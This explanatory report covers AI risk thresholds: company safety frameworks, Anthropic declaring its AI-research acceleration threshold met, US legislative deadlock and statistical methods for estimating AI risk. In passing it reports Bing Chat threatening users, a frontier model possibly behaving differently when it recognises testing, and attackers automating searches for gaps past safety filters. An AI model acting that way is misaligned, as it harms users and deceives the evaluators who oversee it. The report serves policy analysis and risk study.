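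Setting a risk tolerance is part of that weakest area. Stelling and colleagues use the term for a risk threshold that a company sets for itself. In their scheme, a company would first state its tolerance, then determine which test results signal a dangerous level of ability and how well its safeguards must perform at that point to keep the residual risk below the tolerance. Every company scored below 25% on defining a tolerance. The companies' frameworks tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the triggers and safeguards based on them are strict enough.

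The overall scores call for some caution because the researchers checked only whether companies' documents contained certain commitments. They did not assess the quality of those commitments or the companies' conduct, so a score may not reflect how carefully a company behaves. SaferAI's researchers had also helped develop the ideal they scored companies against, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that earned the top score. The finding on risk tolerance is less vulnerable to these objections because anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability and a severity.

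Vague wording also weakens the laws that depend on these documents. Under SB 53, California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues found that most companies qualify major actions, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company that promised only to consider a pause can keep that promise by considering one, even if it decides not to pause. The researchers also note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

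### When Anthropic met its own threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of the thresholds in its policy. The episode is unusually well documented and shows how a threshold works when the company that set it also decides whether it has been met.

The threshold concerns AI systems that automate or dramatically speed up research. Anthropic applies it for now to AI research, because faster progress there could quickly bring on all the other dangers in its policy. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically. To count an acceleration as dramatic, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double both the fastest pace it has sustained without significant help from AI and the pace it would otherwise expect. Automation must also plausibly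 account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean that one year brings as much progress as two ordinary years, with the yearly gains multiplied together. In its example, computation triples in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years of progress in one would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

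Anthropic came very close to this threshold months before it announced anything. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the nonprofit evaluator METR saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 gives a 76-fold gain and a factor of two gives an 81-fold one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The threshold is a warning sign, and crossing it does not mean that risk has reached an unacceptable level.

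METR also assessed Anthropic's progress up to October and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. By the arithmetic of Anthropic's example, that range corresponds to a gain of between 17-fold and 729-fold in a year. The policy sets a threshold of exactly two but no standard of proof for deciding whether such an estimate meets it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read the same evidence and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

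Four days after that post, on 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned sale of shares. The company had written on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but it had now determined that it had met it. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the amendment, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that the two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. He found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so people who did not read the investor prospectus could easily have missed the news.

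A good reason to let expectations count is that test results show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. A rule that required proof would trigger safeguards late, and the delay would matter most when progress was fastest.

Outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. According to Zinner, the withheld material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic used its discretion to declare a threshold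 met when it could have waited, which is reassuring about this decision. But a less cautious developer could use the same discretion to expect a factor of 1.9 indefinitely, and the public couldn't show that it was wrong.

### What crossing the threshold changed

The immediate consequences were modest. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. On 2 December, it still listed the July version of the policy as current.

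In that version, Anthropic says that at this threshold it plans to pursue ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It will assess its models' behaviour systematically and make its internal search for jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) more effective than the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them. Anthropic had met a similar goal for finding jailbreaks before it declared the threshold met. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it completed that work on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of outside testing of its biological weapons filters between April and September.

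These plans bind Anthropic only loosely. GovAI says that at this threshold the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals" on which it will grade its progress. Its plans for external review are more specific. If a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need, at least one external reviewer must receive a nearly complete version. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their assessment, including any disagreement, but they cannot block a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case rests largely on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, the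 board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve.

Anthropic had a stricter policy until February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it had pledged to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be sure the model would be safe. The company replaced the pledge with more flexible responses, partly because it worried about competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that halting AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, but that the industry needs to slow down enough to proceed safely. He wants legislation to include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Meanwhile, Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to that of employees.

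Anthropic's current policy still requires delay in one case. If Anthropic has built such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Anthropic decides whether it has that lead, and the duty ends when it no longer believes the lead is significant.

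## Why binding risk thresholds for AI are absent

Researchers, companies and politicians give several reasons against a legal limit on AI risk. Even a good reason may not explain why no such limit exists, because a bill can also fail when time runs out or a single senator objects.

### The argument for waiting

The main argument for waiting has three premises:

1. A risk threshold needs reliable estimates of the risk it limits.
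2. Nobody can yet estimate the risks of frontier models reliably.
3. An unreliable threshold is worse than none.

Reliable estimates are most clearly needed when the threshold is a strict rule. If a regulator must refuse every model with a yearly risk above 1 in 5,000, any error in the estimate can cause a wrong decision. Koessler and colleagues argue that the more a decision depends on a risk threshold, the more reliable the estimates should be.

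The closer a risk estimate is to the limit, the more reliable it has to be. Poor estimates can therefore identify extreme cases, but they leave many others undecided. If the limit is 1 in 5,000 and estimates could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, a model estimated at 1 in a million would still meet the limit, and a model estimated at 1 in 20 would still fail. Estimates between 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 50 would not show whether a model meets the limit, and the hypothetical model with a residual risk of 1 in 20,000 falls in that range.

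A threshold can also trigger steps short of cancelling a release. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing one could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests with outside evaluators. A false alarm would then lead to some extra work instead of a cancelled release. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

The claim that current estimates are unreliable is well supported. Besides the shortage of accident data, Koessler and colleagues point out that researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail, and that rare disasters are hard to estimate in any industry. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence on who might want to misuse them. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers,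 adds that AI could fail in ways nobody has seen before.

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). This objection is strongest for harms with no precedent, such as a model escaping human control, and weaker for harms like cybercrime that were already recorded before AI.

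Casper and colleagues agree that there is little evidence, but they argue that this is partly because there are no rules. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, although other developers could have learned from one. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court. Governments may therefore face long delays if they rely on companies to volunteer the evidence.

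A clean safety record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and that those successes made engineers less attentive to warnings. Nine flights without a disaster are weak evidence of safety, because they rule out only failure rates above about 28% per flight, with 95% confidence.

Casper and colleagues propose regulation that produces evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. All 15 of their proposals for AI are process rules, such as requirements to register frontier models, report incidents and have third parties assess risks. They argue that limited understanding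 is a reason to adopt such rules sooner.

They also concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. A binding risk threshold is such a rule, since it forbids some releases. Their paper therefore makes a good case for accountability measures now but does not show that governments should already set a binding threshold.

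### Whether a bad threshold is worse than none

The argument for waiting depends most on its third premise. Without that premise, poor estimates could equally justify a cautious threshold.

Supporters of waiting often make a milder claim. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in a 2024 article, quoted by Casper and colleagues, that policymakers should pursue "highly committal" policy only if the evidence of risk meets a high standard. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, insisting that regulation be based on "empirical evidence and science".

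The argument for the stronger claim is that a bad threshold can do harm in two ways. If risk estimates are too high, a regulator may keep a useful and fairly safe model off the market. If they are too low, the threshold gives false assurance. Suppose a model's true risk is 1 in 500 but its developer estimates 1 in 20,000. The developer could announce that the model met the legal limit, and officials and customers might stop looking for problems.

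A government that sets no threshold still accepts some level of risk. Koessler and colleagues observe that a company necessarily accepts some risk whenever it releases a model. In their example, it might accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone obtains a biological weapon with the model's help. While governments wait, each developer applies its own limit, usually without stating it, and relies on the same poor estimates that a regulator would have. A public threshold would let people see the limit and give the decision to someone who doesn't profit from the release.

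This reply rebuts the general claim that a bad threshold is worse than none, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about false assurance, because an official pass is more reassuring than a company's private judgement. Regulators can limit false assurance by refusing to treat a low risk estimate as sufficient, as the FAA does with its figure of one in a billion. The argument for waiting is therefore strong against a rule that would approve any model with a low enough estimate. It is much weaker against a threshold that triggers closer scrutiny, or one that can block a release but never guarantees approval.

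Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have often tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence, as with tobacco, acid rain and climate change. They report that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta, had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. The article later carried a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. These ties are a reason to examine the argument closely, but they don't show that it is wrong.

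### Values, incentives and ageing rules

Even with perfect estimates, people would disagree about the limit, because setting it means deciding how much to value a human life, how much weight to give future generations, and how cautious to be when the facts are unclear. Other industries have not settled these questions either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of existing limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. British rules for transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly probability above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels use 1 in a billion. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times stricter, although the two sets of rules cover different activities.

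Both countries nevertheless chose a number, so setting a threshold is possible despite disagreement about values. Such disagreement is harder to resolve for AI because one company's model can cause harm anywhere in the world, including in countries that had no say in the limit. Koessler and colleagues respond that companies already make these value judgements whenever they release a model, and that a difficult public discussion should start early to allow enough time.

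A threshold may also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Suppose a company divides a biological attack into five steps and multiplies their probabilities. If one assessor halves the estimate for each step, the final figure is 32 times too low. A true risk of 1 in 1,000 becomes an estimate of 1 in 32,000, well below a limit of 1 in 5,000, even though none of the five changes looks outrageous. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a different assessor, bringing in outsiders, and having regulators check the result.

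A company that has spent a fortune on a model has a strong incentive to judge its risk acceptable, however high it is. A threshold fixed in advance stops the company from moving the limit to suit the model, though the company can still understate the risk in its estimate. Outsiders can check the assumptions in a published calculation against evidence, and they have much less to check when a company simply declares a risk acceptable. Most of this advantage disappears if the company keeps its calculation secret.

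The third worry is that technology changes faster than law, so any fixed rule will soon be outdated. This is a serious problem for compute thresholds, but not for a limit on the probability of 50 deaths, which does not depend on how a model works. Koessler and colleagues add that a risk threshold lets companies find cheaper or better safeguards, while a rule that prescribes particular safeguards may keep bad ones in place. However, regulators using a risk threshold need enough expertise to check each company's estimates, and perhaps to produce their own. Legislatures have so far adopted compute thresholds, which become outdated fastest, so fear of outdated rules cannot fully explain why risk thresholds are missing.

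### What a risk threshold would add

Koessler and colleagues' most basic argument for risk thresholds is that they limit risk itself, which is what the public cares about. Compute and capability thresholds limit it only indirectly. If a model contributes to an epidemic, most of the victims will have no connection to the company that built it, so the company's interests are a poor guide to how much risk it should take.

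A common unit would also help companies and regulators decide where to spend money on safety. A developer that sets its capability thresholds for hacking and biology separately might unknowingly accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster from one and 1 in 100,000 from the other. Expressing both as probabilities of the same harm would expose the difference, though Koessler and colleagues admit that estimates could do this without any threshold. The comparison is only as reliable as the weaker estimate. If the hacking figure could be off by a factor of 3 and the biology figure by a factor of 100, the actual risks could differ greatly even if the estimates were equal.

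Estimates alone, however, do not oblige anyone to act. A company can commission a study, learn that its model is riskier than it thought, and release it anyway. A threshold fixes in advance what has to happen when the estimated risk is too high, even if the company only has to call the regulator. The strongest practical argument for setting thresholds before the estimates are good seems to be that companies and regulators would gain experience of acting on estimates while the consequences were still mild.

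### What experts said in a 2024 survey

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about many of these disputes in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They ran the survey from mid-September to mid-October 2024 and published it in August 2025. They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it, and 166 of these 379 people took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and the number of answers per statement fell from about 160 at the start to about 113 at the end.

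| Statement, in shortened form | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
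| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy a system | 1.22 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Risk thresholds should not work as a strict decision rule | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The participants largely agreed that risk estimates are unreliable, but they still wanted risk thresholds that authorities can enforce and outsiders can verify. They were undecided about whether a model that exceeds a threshold should automatically be barred from release, although an average of zero can also result from two opposed camps. They clearly rejected the present arrangement, in which companies set the thresholds, but they also did not want governments to set them alone.

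No method for choosing a limit was a clear favourite. Expert opinion, existing limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis all scored about 0.6. Basing limits on the risks people accept in everyday life, as Britain's nuclear regulators did, scored −0.02.

Private-sector participants were less supportive on some points. They averaged −0.08 on whether companies should base capability thresholds on risk thresholds, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. They averaged 0.5 on whether a company that exceeds a capability threshold should notify an independent public body, compared with 1.33 for the others.

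The survey is weaker evidence for thresholds than the scores suggest. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Some respondents may also have misunderstood the statement about enforcement. Jonas Schuett co-wrote both the survey and the paper by Koessler and colleagues, so the survey is not fully independent support for that paper's proposals. The answers are also two years old. Still, they show that many specialists want thresholds even though they accept that the estimates are poor.

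### What stopped federal legislation in 2026

The political causes are best documented in the United States, where several senators tried to pass AI safety bills in September 2026. The most likely to succeed was a bipartisan bill still under negotiation. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would have created a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A binding threshold requires, among other things, the power to block a model. But Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go.

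Other senators had their own bills. John Kennedy, a Republican, wanted an emergency "kill switch" for AI, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill with Richard Blumenthal. In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to schedule a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The midterm elections were seven weeks away, and in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged that the chance to act before them had essentially gone.

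With so little time left, some sponsors sought unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless any senator objects. Kennedy tried this in mid-September and failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 29 September Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried it with his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, but Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. This account comes from Warner's office, as reported in Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

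The bipartisan talks had also stopped. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that morning that Cruz and the Democrat he was working with, Amy Klobuchar, expected no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties did not yet agree on the bill. Any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the start of the new Congress.

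### The White House accord

Later that day President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that developers of frontier models should set up:

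- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

None of these layers includes a maximum level of risk. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as intended without asking whether the remaining risk is too high. The accord also creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, though it includes a statement that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. He was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign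 voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The administration openly preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised this approach. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

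The documented reasons the Senate talks stalled are that the negotiators had not agreed on a text and that unanimous consent let one senator stop a bill regardless of how many others supported it. The accord did not cause the stall, which began before anyone signed it. It may have made legislation seem less urgent afterwards, but that is hard to show.

Binding risk thresholds are absent despite public concern about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, which The Straits Times reported, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The industry's influence is harder to judge. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, but the donation does not prove that money shaped the policy. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call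 for AI regulation* (2026) shows that some technology executives were asking for regulation themselves.

Events in Washington also can't explain why risk thresholds are missing elsewhere. The EU and California both passed laws for frontier models without setting a maximum level of risk, and the Senate could have done the same even without deadlock. The difficulty of estimating risk and agreeing on a limit probably matters more in those places, although the laws alone can't prove this.

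### State laws and the next Congress

Congress also has to decide what happens to state laws. The Senate draft would have overridden (pre-empted) state AI laws, giving companies one set of rules to follow instead of up to fifty. But in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, 20 organisations asked for a strong federal minimum that states could exceed. They also wanted the government, not AI companies, to set binding safety standards, though they did not propose a maximum level of risk.

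Federal pre-emption matters for risk thresholds because states can try their own rules while Congress is deadlocked. A federal law that overrode state rules on frontier models without setting a threshold could prevent California or New York from adopting one later. People who want strict rules might accept that loss in exchange for a strong federal threshold, but a weak one would leave them worse off than no federal law.

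*The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported in early October that AI industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. Democrats won both houses on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. Cruz will then lose his committee chairmanship, because the majority party chooses the chairs. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

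Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules and can still veto any bill the new Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so a binding federal threshold would need either his signature or many Republican votes.

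## Estimating the risk an AI system poses

If a legislature set a maximum level of risk for AI, someone would have to estimate whether each system stays within it. For a program that looks for tumours in X-ray images, testers can run thousands of images and count the mistakes. Analysts have no comparable count of epidemics that frontier models have helped to cause, so they have to estimate that risk from assumptions, indirect evidence and expert judgement.

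### Counting failures

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its tasks, and testers draw each test independently from the tasks it will meet in use. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does pass them all, testers can rule out any failure rate that would have made such a clean run unlikely. At the conventional 95% confidence, they rule out every p for which the chance of a clean run is below 5%. The boundary is the p that solves

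(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the boundary is p ≈ 3/n.

As in drug trials, showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. A limit of 1 in 1 million takes about 3 million, and aviation's limit of 1 in 1 billion would take about 3 billion. If the system fails once, the 1 in 1,000 limit takes about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000. These tests establish an upper bound on the failure rate, and the true rate may be far lower.

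To estimate risk from a failure rate, an analyst also has to know how often people use the system and how often a failure hurts someone. If a program missed 1 tumour in 1,000 and hospitals used it on 200,000 patients with tumours a year, it would miss 200 of them. If doctors caught nine in ten of those misses, 20 patients a year would go home with an undetected tumour.

### A proposal for statistical certification

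*Bounding the Black Box*, published in April 2026, proposes a way to turn such testing into a legal certificate. A public authority sets a maximum failure rate and defines the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. The developer then uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the maximum. Neither tool needs access to the system's inner workings, so an outside body could repeat the test.

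RoMA measures how reliably a system handles small variations of one input:

1. It takes an input that the system classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies.
2. For each copy, it records how confident the system is in the most likely wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). If they don't, it rescales them and checks again.
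4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often the wrong answer would score high enough to cause an error.

The second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of inputs and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that gives a bound on how much a sample average is likely to differ from the true average.

Because RoMA fits a curve to the scores, it can estimate a tiny failure rate even if none of the altered copies caused an error. That makes it fast, but its estimate depends on a part of the curve where there are no data. On a normal distribution, one-in-a-billion events lie about six standard deviations from the average, and a few thousand samples are too few to check whether the scores still follow the curve that far out.

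The published checks are encouraging for less demanding limits. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where researchers could also calculate the exact answer, RoMA came within 1% of it in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test of how well a language model handles typing errors, RoMA estimated that it would handle 94.44% of them correctly, and the true figure was 94.61%. But that gap of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 in 1,000, which could hide a violation of a 1 in 1,000 limit. The scores in that test also failed the check for a normal distribution, so the method's formal guarantee did not apply.

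The proposal's main example is an automatic emergency braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion operating hours. The regulator divides this allowance among sun glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise in the sensor, and weights each by how often it occurs. The developer then tests the system on altered images of pedestrians. The example illustrates the procedure but includes no measured failure rate.

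It also gives no sample size, although the developer could calculate one in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, showing a failure rate below one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ images, even if the estimated rate for every image were zero. The method as it stands therefore could not certify a braking system to aviation's standard. A limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million images, 500 times as many as the 3/n rule requires. *Bounding the Black Box* acknowledges that the inequality is conservative and could fail systems that are safe enough.

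The more useful part of the proposal is the rule that a public authority, not the developer, sets the acceptable failure rate before anyone tests the system. A regulator could adopt this rule but use a simpler statistical test.

### When the tests do not match use

The 3/n rule and the certificate both assume that testers draw their cases from the conditions the system will meet. Say a braking system misses one pedestrian in 10 million in clear weather and one in 100 in snow. Testers who used 3 million clear-weather images would probably see no failures and conclude that the rate was below one in a million. If 1% of the system's encounters with pedestrians happened in snow, the true rate would be about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the limit.

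For that reason, the proposed certificate covers only the conditions that the regulator defined. *Bounding the Black Box* suggests adding a monitor that detects when the vehicle has left those conditions and brings it to a safe state. Such a monitor is feasible for a camera, because engineers can list most of the things that degrade an image. It is much harder to list the ways people might phrase a request to a language model. According to research the paper cites, leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time after minor changes in wording or format.

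Attackers make the mismatch worse because they search for inputs that get past a safeguard. If a filter lets through one harmful request in a million, an ordinary user may never see it fail, but someone who automates the requests could find a gap and share it. RoMA measures random variation and is not meant to cover deliberate attacks. A frontier model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) record this concern in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts.

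### Building a risk model

Counting past accidents does not work for rare catastrophes. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 15,000 years without an accident to show that the yearly probability is below HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000. A thousand similar chemical plants could together build up that record in 15 years. But for a worldwide epidemic there is only one observation a year, and frontier models change so fast that last year's record may not apply to this year's models.

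Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them. A risk model does the same for harm from AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), most of them at SaferAI, set out one version in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. For an attack in which someone misuses an AI model, analysts estimate the following:

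1. **Scenario.** They specify who attacks whom, and how. For cyberattacks, the categories of attacker, target and method gave 560 combinations, so the researchers chose a small set based on past attacks and plausibility.
2. **Actors.** They estimate how many people or groups would try such an attack. AI could raise this number by making the attack possible for less skilled people.
3. **Attempts.** They estimate how often each group would try in a year. AI could raise this too, by speeding up slow work.
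4. **Success rate.** They split the attack into steps that must all succeed, such as getting into a network and then spreading through it. They estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones worked, and multiply the results.
5. **Damage.** They estimate the cost of each successful attack, in money or lives.

They do this first for attackers without AI, mainly from historical records, and then for attackers who have it. (Whether "without AI" is the right comparison is a separate question.) The expected yearly loss in each case is

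actors × attempts per actor × success rate × damage per success

Murray and colleagues also checked whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, wrote false justifications for them and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is a good sign, though the test involved only one expert and one model.

### An invented example

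All the figures in this example are invented. Criminals attack large companies, and analysts compare a world with a particular AI model to one without it.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 100 | 120 |
| Success rate | 2% | 3% |
| Expected successes per year | 2 | 3.6 |
| Cost of each success | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $1 billion | $1.8 billion |

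The extra attacks alone would raise the loss to $1.2 billion, and the higher success rate alone would raise it to $1.5 billion. Together they raise it to $1.8 billion, because the two effects multiply.

The 3% success rate with the model is the hardest figure to estimate. If it could be anywhere from 2.1% to 6%, the expected loss is between $1.26 billion and $3.6 billion, which is $260 million to $2.6 billion more than the original $1 billion. A roughly threefold uncertainty about the success rate therefore produces a tenfold uncertainty about how much harm the model adds.

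A risk threshold in the general form requires a probability rather than an expected loss. Suppose the law limits the chance of losing $2 billion or more in a year, which here means four or more successful attacks. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, that chance is about 14% without the model and 49% with it. Across the uncertain range, the chance with the model runs from 25% to 93%, so the model could meet a 30% limit or far exceed it.

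Testers could try to measure the success rate directly by running simulated attacks with and without the model. They would need roughly 3,800 attempts with the model and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%. For a single step of the attack, where the model might raise the success rate from 25% to 35%, they would need only about 330 of each. The smaller number of attempts is a good practical reason to divide an attack into steps.

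Dividing an attack into steps and estimating each one separately creates a problem, because an AI model that helps with one step probably helps with others. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If the model raises every step to 60%, the attack succeeds almost 8% of the time. An analyst who had evidence about only one step and raised only that one would estimate less than 4%. Jackson and colleagues find that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, usually without good reason. Modelling the connections is laborious, since 5 parameters form 10 pairs and 10 parameters form 45.

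A risk model also covers only the kinds of attack that its builders included. Workshop participants suggested that many current estimates are therefore lower bounds, which can show that a system exceeds a limit but not that it is below it.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities

Analysts rarely have direct data on how much AI helps attackers, so they ask specialists for probabilities using a structured method called expert elicitation. They often give the specialists results from a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach on one step of a cyberattack.

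In the researchers' scenario, a criminal group has used deceptive emails to get into a large company's systems and now needs working malicious software. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of success at this step without AI. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each challenge, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if the group had a language model that could solve that challenge but nothing harder.

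The experts had 15 minutes per challenge. They made an estimate alone, discussed it in a small group and then revised it. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings, and the experts didn't have to agree. The researchers averaged their final answers. For the easiest challenge, one expert's estimate fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion.

With the language models of the time, the experts put the group's chance of success at 30–35%. For a model that could solve the hardest challenges, the estimate was 40–65%. Much of that range came from a disagreement between the two discussion groups. On the fourth challenge, members of one group gave final answers of 55–60% and members of the other gave 33%, so the average of about 48% matches neither group's view. The first group thought that a model able to solve such puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills, while the second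 thought that solving tidy puzzles was weak evidence about real attacks, which involve many connected problems.

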